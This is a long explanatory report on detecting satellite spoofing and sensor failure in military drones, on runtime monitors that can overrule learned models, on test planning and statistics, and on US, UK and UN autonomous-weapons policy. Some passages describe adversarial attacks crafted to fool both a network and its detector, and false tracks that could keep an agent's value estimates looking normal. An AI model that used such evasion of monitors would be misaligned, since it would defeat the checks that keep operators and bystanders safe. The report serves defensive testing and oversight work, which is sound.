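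e² / σ² + ln σ²

If the actual error is 10 metres, the penalty is 100 points for a predicted σ of 1 metre, 9.2 for 100 metres, and 5.6 for 10 metres. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the actual error. In use, the software abstains when σ exceeds a limit.

But the penalty applies only during training, so on an unfamiliar input σ is as much a guess as the answer. The Air Force recogniser that overestimated its own accuracy had this problem. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods on deliberately altered data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the alteration increased, though those from groups of separately trained networks stayed comparatively reliable.

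Conformal prediction gives a firmer limit on a network's error. Engineers run the finished network on 999 fresh examples, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the limit. The next error has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying within it, however poor the network is. This guarantee depends on the next input coming from the same conditions as the 999 examples, and a sensor failure changes those conditions.

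### Monitoring an agent's value estimates

A drone can learn to fly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In one common design, one network, the actor, chooses the next action, and another, the critic, estimates the total reward the drone can still expect. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), Panda and Guo use the critic's estimates to detect slow GNSS spoofing. They trained a simulated drone to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. On normal flights, the critic's value gradually approached zero as the drone neared the goal, but after spoofing began, the value stayed low.

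Their detector tracks the run length, the number of steps since the values last changed their pattern:

1. It records the average and spread of the critic's values on normal flights.
2. At each step of a new flight, it calculates how well the latest value fits each possible run length.
3. It updates the probability of each run length, allowing for a small fixed chance that a new run has just begun.
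4. It raises an alarm when the most probable run length falls below a limit.

Suppose the values stay near −0.2 for 100 steps and then drop to −0.8. One low value could be chance, but after several, the best explanation is that a new run began at the drop. The most probable run length then falls from more than 100 steps to the few steps since the drop.

In the tests, the false position began moving away from the true one 100 seconds into the flight and reached a fixed point 50 steps later. Panda and Guo report nearly perfect accuracy over 20 test flights. An autoencoder raised more false alarms, while a standard statistical test and thresholds on the radio signal missed more attacks. The paper gives the error rates only as a graph and does not report the detection delay. With only 20 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent per flight at 95 per cent confidence, even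 if the detector had made no mistakes.

The comparison did not include an inertial cross-check, which should have done well because, by the end of the 50 steps, the receiver was reporting a stationary position while the drone was still moving.

A more basic problem is that the critic calculates its values from the false position. The values stayed low because the drone never appeared to reach its goal. If a false track appeared to lead there normally, the values could look normal even as the real drone flew elsewhere. A low value can also have causes other than spoofing, such as an unusually awkward obstacle. The method therefore detects apparent trouble with the task, which only sometimes coincides with false sensor data.

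### Comparing satellite positions with a reading of the scene

A vision-language model is a network trained on pictures and text so that it can answer questions about a picture in words. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) used two such models to check a car's satellite position. For each four-second period, the model receives up to 12 camera frames and a sentence giving the changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and classifies the car as going straight, stopped, turning left or turning right. Other software makes the same classification from the satellite positions, and a disagreement indicates spoofing.

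The models were trained on drives in Tokyo and tested in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with a different camera and traffic on the other side of the road. They classified 23 to 32 per cent of manoeuvres correctly before this training and 95 per cent afterwards. Without pictures, they still classified 82 to 86 per cent correctly, so most of the information came from the motion sensors.

Aldeen and colleagues created the attacks by editing coordinates recorded on real drives. The system detected all 10 false turns and all 20 cases in which the recorded position moved while the car stood still. Depending on the model, it detected 53 or 56 of the 60 cases in which the recorded position froze while the car moved.

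These samples are small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. The 60 frozen-position cases are four-second windows that can start just one frame apart, so they could all come from less than half a minute of driving. Aldeen and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate, but the two models misread 8 and 17 per cent of the windows when the car was going straight.

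The frozen-position result also suggests that the language model may not have been needed. The software first compares the speed implied by the satellite positions with the wheel speed, and calls the model only to confirm a lasting disagreement. One model wrongly classified the moving car as stopped in three windows, and the other did so in five. These errors would have cancelled alarms that the speed comparison had raised correctly.

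Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover slow drift. The software treats any satellite-derived speed below 2 metres per second as stationary, so the reported position of a parked car could drift by about 7 kilometres in an hour without an alarm. A drone that flies straight for hours would give the method little evidence, because a false track parallel to the real one implies the same manoeuvre. The models also need 14 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

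The paper's conclusion claims that an attack would fail even if it falsified both the satellite signals and the camera. No experiment in the paper tests this, and an earlier section excludes attacks on the camera.

### False alarms over a five-hour flight

The studies report their results in different units, which makes them look more alike than they are:

| Study | Data | Attack | Detected | False alarms |
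|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Guo | Simulated drone flights | Position moves to a fixed point in 50 steps | Nearly all | Few, shown only in a graph |
| Aldeen and colleagues | Real drives, edited coordinates | False turns, false movement, frozen position | 10 of 10, 20 of 20, 53–56 of 60 | No separate figure |
| Liu and Papadimitratos, network positions only | Driving data, simulated attacks and networks | Gradually growing deviation | 81–96% of false positions | 5–15% of genuine positions |
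| The same method | Phones at Jammertest 2024 | Real spoofing, with some jamming | 36–54% of false positions | 5–15% of genuine positions |
| *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding* | Data from a second location | Gradual spoofing | More than 99.8% of spoofed samples | 9–13% of genuine samples |

Detection delay gets the least attention. Aldeen and colleagues' method needs a four-second window plus about half a second of computing for each query. Liu and Papadimitratos report maximum delays of 5 to 12 seconds for methods that use only motion sensors, at false-alarm rates of 5 to 15 per cent. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

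A false-alarm rate means little until the assessor knows how often the detector runs the test. At 1 per cent a minute, a five-hour flight contains 300 chances of a false alarm, and the probability of avoiding all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in five hours | Chance of a flight without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a second | 900 | Practically zero |
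| 1% a minute | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% a minute | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% a minute | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.0033% a minute | 0.01 | 99% |

The top row corresponds to the lowest false-alarm rate that Liu and Papadimitratos discuss, since their phones received a satellite position every second. The bottom row means one false alarm in 500 hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is no higher than this, a manufacturer would need about 1,500 hours of varied recordings with no false alarms.

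Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the 900 false alarms to about two if successive tests were independent. But the phone software bases each decision on the last 15 positions, so successive tests share 14 positions and tend to be wrong together. Liu and Papadimitratos did not study how to combine successive alarms.

Because attacks are rare, a larger share of the alarms will be false, as happened with the recogniser when targets were rare. In the second-location test, 72 per cent of the alarms from the paper's own network were correct, but its published rates imply that about a quarter of the samples were spoofed. If one sample in 100 were spoofed, only about 7 per cent of the same network's alarms would be correct.

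### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A test with fixed attacks shows how well a detector works against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a network. Some of the methods had worked well against the attacks their designers tried, but Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by designing alterations to fool both the network and the detector.

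That experiment gave the attacker control over every pixel. Someone who broadcasts false satellite signals has much less control over what reaches the receiver, because distance, reflections and the vehicle's own movement all change the signals on the way. The result is a reason to doubt untested claims, but it doesn't prove that every spoofing detector would fail.

None of the spoofing studies in the table describes an attack designed against its own detector. Panda and Guo gave the false signals realistic strength and timing, which defeats checks on the radio signal, but did not choose a false track that would keep the critic's values normal. Aldeen and colleagues leave attacks optimised against their system to future work. Liu and Papadimitratos assume an attacker can jam Wi-Fi and mobile networks but not falsify them, though jamming alone would remove the reference that their network-only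 version needs. Argo and colleagues call for future evaluations to include adaptive attacks, on many different devices and in realistic surroundings.

An opponent may also want to cause alarms. If the drone discards a channel after every alarm, unusual but harmless-looking interference could make it give up a satellite position that is still correct. A more sensitive detector is easier to exploit this way, so a high detection rate does not show that the system is safer with the detector than without it.

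### A simple monitor that can overrule the network

Engineers can put a small conventional program, called a monitor, between the network and the controls instead of relying on the network to judge its own input. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017, describes this arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. The monitor checks the network's output against a few fixed rules, and a simpler backup takes over if the output breaks one.

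One rule for image matching could use the drone's top speed. If the drone cannot exceed 60 metres per second over the ground, two position estimates a minute apart should differ by no more than 3.6 kilometres, plus a margin for measurement error. Engineers can check this rule on paper, and it holds over snow, at night and for villages that nobody photographed. It limits how far a wrong match can move the estimate, but it does not show whether a match is correct.

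The monitor needs data from a channel other than the one it is checking. It also has to detect failures that leave the network's answer plausible. For target recognition, simple rules can reject an object that is the wrong size or outside a permitted area, but they cannot distinguish a military truck from a civilian one.

In the system built by Aldeen and colleagues, the language model can cancel an alarm from the speed comparison, so a mistake by the model can hide a failure that the comparison had found. Letting the model only add alarms would prevent this, but it would produce more false alarms, because those from both detectors would count.

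### The dispute over learned detection

Developers argue that learned checks find patterns that fixed thresholds miss. Panda and Guo say that conventional thresholds often miss gradual drift. They also argue that nobody can collect representative labelled attacks in advance, because attackers tailor them to the mission and the defences, which favours models of normal behaviour over classifiers trained on such attacks. Their simulation supports the argument, and at Jammertest, Liu and Papadimitratos's method found more of the false positions than ordinary filters did.

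Neither result isolates the benefit of learning. Much of the phone software consists of explicit equations for motion and uncertainty, and the learned part only turns their output into a score. A threshold can also apply to averaged innovations instead of single measurements, and averaging exposed a slow drift in the earlier example without any training. The developers' case is stronger for cameras, where no formula describes how fog or a dirty lens changes a picture.

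Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy organisation, argued in April 2026 that a targeting algorithm will give confident wrong answers in a new environment, and that neither operators nor current systems can consistently identify these errors in real time. Its example is Maven, the Pentagon's software for analysing drone and satellite pictures. The Pentagon had trained Maven on data from the Middle East, mainly Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until it was also trained on new satellite pictures.

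The Maven case supports the claim that performance drops in unfamiliar places. It is weaker evidence that the drop goes unnoticed, because Maven's users noticed it, though they had more time than a drone operator has. ARI also cites a second Patriot accident in the 2003 Iraq war. After the Tornado was shot down, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A commander then ordered them to ready status as a preparation, not knowing or having forgotten that this would automatically start an engagement. The case shows that a person's formal control can mean little under pressure, but the commander's mistake was about how the controls worked, not about whether the sensor data was bad.

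Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI-enabled weapons to share the weaknesses of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that appear only in certain conditions. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says generative AI cannot reliably verify its own work. This is a reason not to use a vision-language model as the final check, although the one in Alabama only had to choose between four manoeuvres, which is much easier than open-ended reasoning. Cummings recommends strict testing on real test ranges rather than a ban. The drop in detection between simulation and Jammertest is a good reason for such tests.

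Others would use a learned detector's output as advice but base the final decision on a conventional monitor. The second-location test supports this view, because the networks still detected the attacks but raised too many false alarms. The frozen-position errors in Alabama also support it, because a comparison of two speeds was more reliable than the model that checked it. The main objection is that a simple monitor also misses some failures, especially those involving targets and slow drifts that stay within its limits, where a learned detector could help most.

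None of these studies tests a learned detector and a conventional monitor, each alone and then together, on the same real attacks. Until a manufacturer makes this comparison, an assessor has no basis for removing a conventional check that a network seems to make unnecessary. The assessor can still give a learned detector credit for failures it has caught in real recordings from the same sensors and similar surroundings, provided its false-alarm rate in those recordings is low enough for the length of the flight.

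## Testing the safeguard and deciding what an alarm triggers

An alarm protects people only if the vehicle responds appropriately and in time. The test team therefore needs to test the detector and the response together, against a definition of success that it writes down before the first trial.

### What counts as a pass

A system passes a trial if it detects the failure before the error matters and then responds as its designers and users agreed. The drone from the earlier examples flies at 50 metres per second with a tactical-grade inertial unit and a permitted error of 1 kilometre. A false satellite signal pulls it sideways at 5 metres per second, and the cross-check raises an alarm after 60 seconds, when the drone is 300 metres off.

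If the software only switches off the satellite input, its speed estimate may still contain the false 5 metres per second. In that case, the position error reaches the 1-kilometre limit 140 seconds later, even without inertial drift. If the software goes back to an estimate saved just before the attack, the drone has its usual coasting time of about four and a half minutes, less the 60 seconds already elapsed. That leaves 210 seconds, or 10.5 kilometres of flight. A longer response, such as flying 300 kilometres home, fails the trial unless another channel supplies a position on the way.

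For target recognition, the deadline is the last moment when a person or system can still call off the attack. A correct alarm after that moment counts as a missed detection.

The test team needs a radar or optical tracker on the ground to know where the drone really was, because a GPS logger on the drone would be jammed or spoofed along with the receiver under test. The team also has to include flights without any failure, because a drone that aborted every flight would pass all the flights with one. A spoofed drone that raises no alarm has failed the test, even if it happens to come down in an empty field.

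### Six responses to an alarm

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the channel and coast | Inertial sensors good enough for the remaining distance | The error grows, and after a false alarm the drone has given up a good channel |
| Return | A position or heading for the whole way back | The drone misses its base, or brings explosives back to it |
| Land or ditch | A height measurement, and clear ground or water below | The drone comes down among people |
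| Ask an operator | A radio link, enough time, and evidence from another channel | The operator approves the false data |
| Withhold the weapon | A command path that the alarm can block | The drone still has to end its flight somewhere |
| Disarm | A fuze that can return to a safe state | Explosives remain on the ground for somebody to find |

Most vehicles need several of these responses in sequence. A drone might withhold its weapon at the first alarm and coast while it searches for a camera match. If it finds none within the safe coasting time, it could disarm and land in an empty area that planners chose beforehand. The dependency audit applies to this sequence too, because a drone that needs satellite positioning to find the area has no fallback when that positioning fails.

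A detector can have a more sensitive threshold when the response to its alarm is easy to reverse. At the false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a minute considered earlier, a detector raises about three false alarms in a five-hour flight. If each one blocks the weapon for a minute, the weapon is unavailable for about three minutes, but if any false alarm ends the mission, about 95 per cent of healthy flights never finish.

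### Safe defaults and explosives

By default, the ArduPilot autopilot lands a multicopter when it detects that its position estimate is unreliable. This is sensible for a two-kilogram camera drone, since a bad landing might break a propeller or a car window. If the drone carries explosives, landing leaves a warhead in a field or a street, and returning home flies it towards the launch crew. Some of the drones that strayed into Finland carried explosives. Self-destruction in the air protects anyone who would have found the wreck, but fragments fall on whatever is below.

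Disarming avoids more of these dangers, but it depends on when the alarm comes. An alarm that comes before the weapon arms can prevent arming. After that, the fuze needs a way to return to a safe state, which not every design has. Fuze designers already avoid relying on a single channel. The US military standard for fuze safety, MIL-STD-1316, calls for at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, such as the acceleration at launch. The idea that a stray weapon should become harmless dates back at least to 1907, when Hague Convention VIII banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

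Military users also count the cost of a lost mission. A simple rule is to break off when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H is the expected harm to third parties if the drone continues on false data, and L is the loss from giving up a mission that would have succeeded. If H is nine times L, breaking off is right once p exceeds 10 per cent. In the second-location test of the spoofing detector, p was about 7 per cent with rare attacks. At that value, breaking off after a single alarm would be right only if H were more than 13 times L.

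H depends on what lies below the drone. The software looks this up on a map using the drone's estimated position, which may be wrong after an alarm. In the earlier example, the tactical unit's error was about 9 kilometres at the far side of the jammed area. A cautious rule would set H for the most dangerous place within 9 kilometres of the estimated position, so a drone that seems to be over forest would behave as if it were over a town if there were one within that distance.

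The law of war limits how far a commander may trade civilian harm against a mission. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting people in war, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Within such limits, US policy gives weight to the mission. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

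The directive's wording is defensible, because an opponent with a cheap jammer could defeat any weapon that aborts its mission at every alarm, and a ship that holds its fire against an incoming missile may lose its crew. But the people under a stray drone gain nothing from the mission and never agreed to the risk. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", so a weapon's users have to set one before anyone can test against it.

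### The operator as a backup

A human operator adds protection only by noticing something that the software missed. Suppose an automatic check misses 10 per cent of failures. If the operator has independent evidence and catches half of those, 5 per cent of failures still go undetected. If the operator sees only the software's false position on a map and catches one in ten, 9 per cent go undetected.

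In *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel argues that the data a system receives in battle will always vary more than the data engineers used to build and test it. Some failures caused by bad data are therefore certain to happen, although nobody can foresee what form they will take. His earlier UNIDIR report, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A drone may perform identically in every trial and still surprise its users, because they send it into situations they can't foresee. An operator who knows the drone's test record but not what its sensors are currently receiving can't tell whether that record still applies.

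The operator also often has little time. If an alarm comes 3 kilometres before the target, a drone flying at 50 metres per second will arrive in 60 seconds. Suppose the picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 15 seconds to turn from another task and 20 more to compare the picture with a map. That leaves 23 seconds for a decision and a command. At 150 metres per second, the drone arrives in 20 seconds, while the operator is still comparing the picture with the map. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute, and in that time they confirmed a wrong classification.

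A jammer may cut the radio link along with the satellite signal, so the system needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach the operator. Losing the link stops the attack if the drone needs the operator's approval, but if the drone attacks unless the operator objects, it removes the safeguard just when jamming makes it most necessary. The directive is closer to the approval rule. A system that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This depends on the system recognising that it is outside those limits, which a spoofed drone may not do.

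US policy does not require human approval for every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think tank analysis of the version before 2023, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The present version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Targeting principles from April 2026 go further and foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official meant present practice, since the passage on AI initiating actions is in a chapter on the future.

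Trials can measure how much an operator contributes. Operators take part without knowing which runs contain a failure, and the team counts both the failures they catch and the healthy missions they stop. The team should also compare displays, because an operator can see that the satellite and inertial positions disagree if the screen shows them separately, each with its likely error, but not if it shows a single dot on a map.

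### The test plan

1. Make each channel fail on its own, in some runs by removing its data and in others by supplying false but well-formed data.
2. Combine failures, especially those that the dependency audit traced to a common cause.
3. Include slow drifts and faults that come and go.
4. Repeat the cases at night, in cloud and snow, over water and over each type of ground on the planned routes.
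5. Let an independent team study the safeguard and look for ways around it.
6. Run the tests again after every software update.

Even a modest test plan has many cases. Four channels, such as satellite positioning, camera, altimeter and radio link, can each go missing or turn false, which gives 8 single failures and 24 pairs. Testing these in five sets of conditions makes 160 cases, and 300 flights for each would be 48,000, so simulation has to cover most of them. Bench tests, which feed artificial signals through a cable to the real receiver and autopilot, can cover many more. Flights at an authorised range then check whether the simulation and bench results are correct. This check matters because Liu and Papadimitratos saw detection drop between simulation and Jammertest.

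Slow failures need long trials. In the earlier example, a drift of 0.1 metres per second took ten minutes to detect, so a five-minute trial would end too soon. Faults that come and go may never raise an alarm. For example, if the software takes one reading a second and needs three bad ones in a row, it will miss a false signal that lasts two seconds in every ten. Each return of good data may also restart the coasting clock. The order of events matters too, so some runs should put false signals straight after an outage, as the DO-384 procedure does.

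The independent team should know how the safeguard works, including its thresholds, and see the result of each attempt before planning the next. It should not report to the manager whose deadline depends on a pass. Because the team searches for the worst case, its success rate is a poor estimate of how often the system will fail in service, and its runs should not be pooled with other test runs to calculate that rate. Even a single failure is a defect that should be repaired if the team can reproduce it. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how long the team looked.

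A retrained network needs testing like a new part, even if the code around it is unchanged. The team should rerun every case that has ever failed and add a new random selection, because developers can unintentionally tune a system to a fixed set of tests. The directive requires tests after a change to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram AI systems with new data. These requirements are hard to meet together because test flights can't be completed overnight, although thousands of simulated runs may be.

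### How many runs are enough

If a safeguard fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 runs, this is the same calculation as for 300 minutes without a false alarm, and it gives just under 5 per cent. So 300 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The required number is roughly 3 / p, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean runs. Any failure during the series raises the number:

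| Failures in the series | Runs to support a rate below 1% | Runs to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,800 |

If 2,000 drones fly through interference, a 1 per cent rate of failures that the safeguard does not handle means 20 such failures, and a 0.1 per cent rate means two. The difference is therefore worth testing for when a military launches thousands of drones.

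The result holds only for conditions like those of the test. If just ten of the 300 runs took place over snow at night, the failure rate in those conditions could still be many times higher than 1 per cent, and the overall figure might not show it.

Runs on the same day also tend to succeed or fail together, because they share the weather, the ground and the interference. Suppose the team flies ten runs on each of 30 days, and the results within a day have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs are then worth only

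300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

independent ones, and they support a failure rate below 5.5 per cent, not 1 per cent. Spreading the same number of runs over more days and places would give stronger evidence.

Restarting the count after a failure can also mislead. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, about one in 20 series of 300 tests will have no failures by luck. A manufacturer who starts again after each failure, having made repairs that change nothing, has a 63 per cent chance of getting a series with no failures within 20 attempts. The assessor therefore needs to see every series, including the abandoned ones.

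Governments have agreed on figures like these before. A 1996 protocol on landmines allows no more than one in 1,000 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to still work as a mine 120 days after delivery. To support a claim of compliance by testing alone, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 mines without a failure.

### What US and British policy demand

The US directive covers sensor failure more directly than most military policies. Weapons must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" and must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Those that use AI must be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A manufacturer therefore can't excuse an attack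 on the wrong place by showing that the software processed a false position correctly.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. A substantial change in the software, the surroundings or the expected countermeasures can require a new approval. This review does not cover weapons that only attack targets a person has selected. A drone flying to coordinates an operator entered would normally be exempt, even though a false position could bring it to a different building. It must still meet the design and testing requirements. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

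Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for developing and testing such weapons, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how closely projects follow the rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about a separate set of guidelines for responsible AI. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials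 on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish a rate, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody would learn that conditions had moved outside those of the tests.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by late November no public report showed that the Pentagon had issued the new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could let it cover new kinds of interference sooner. But in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the concern that a rapid revision could shorten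 testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators.

Other recent decisions favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that applies only to weapons against drones. Under the order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and a system cannot be given a second safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when the earlier review covered similar conditions. A new type of jammer in the area may matter as much as new software, so it is important whether reviewers count it as a material change.

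MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which autonomous systems the Pentagon expands. Combat is a poor way to measure a safeguard because nobody controls the failures or records the true track, although it does provide real, adaptive opponents that are hard to reproduce on a range. Without a record of the true track, investigators can learn little from a flight, as with the stray drones in the Baltic region.

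The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). One of its five ethical principles requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", so each project must show that its system meets this standard. The ministry explained in 2022 that this means testing regularly, particularly when a system continues to learn or moves to a new setting. Unlike the American directive, the British policy covers unarmed vehicles, such as a scout drone that uses learned image matching. Neither policy sets a failure rate or prescribes a response to a lost channel, so each project has to propose and defend its own.

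### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its directive requires legal reviews before development and again before fielding, and also covers modifications.

Such a review depends on test results. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and whether a drone is such a weapon may depend on what it does without satellite positioning. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews lists accuracy and reliability among the facts that reviewers need. If trials took place only in clear weather without interference, a lawyer has no basis for approving use in a jammed area. The reviewer could approve the weapon with conditions,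 for example that the drone must have a second source of position wherever spoofing is likely.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method, and states don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom check whether reviewers considered sensor failure. Short deadlines can also weaken a review. The US order on weapons against drones calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information. That is enough time if the file already contains trials with failed channels, but not enough to run the trials.

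### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of work. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

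Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations on a binding text. Ukraine, whose drones have strayed into NATO countries, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention has fewer parties than that, but it works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

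WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. According to the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, which is one military reason for avoiding firm limits. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

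The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and organisations want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons for ethical reasons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition called the new mandate watered down, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible.

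The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as on those that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test for unpredictability, and the result would depend largely on the test conditions. A drone that passes 3,000 runs with working satellite signals may be highly unpredictable without them. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told WGCU that autonomous weapons may not distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. This could happen even with every channel working correctly, and adding another sensor would help only if the software could interpret what people were doing.

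If the experts can't agree by 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did to create the Ottawa Convention. Countries that opposed binding rules could then stay out. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention, but according to WGCU, the country stopped deploying landmines over time and reduced its stockpiles.
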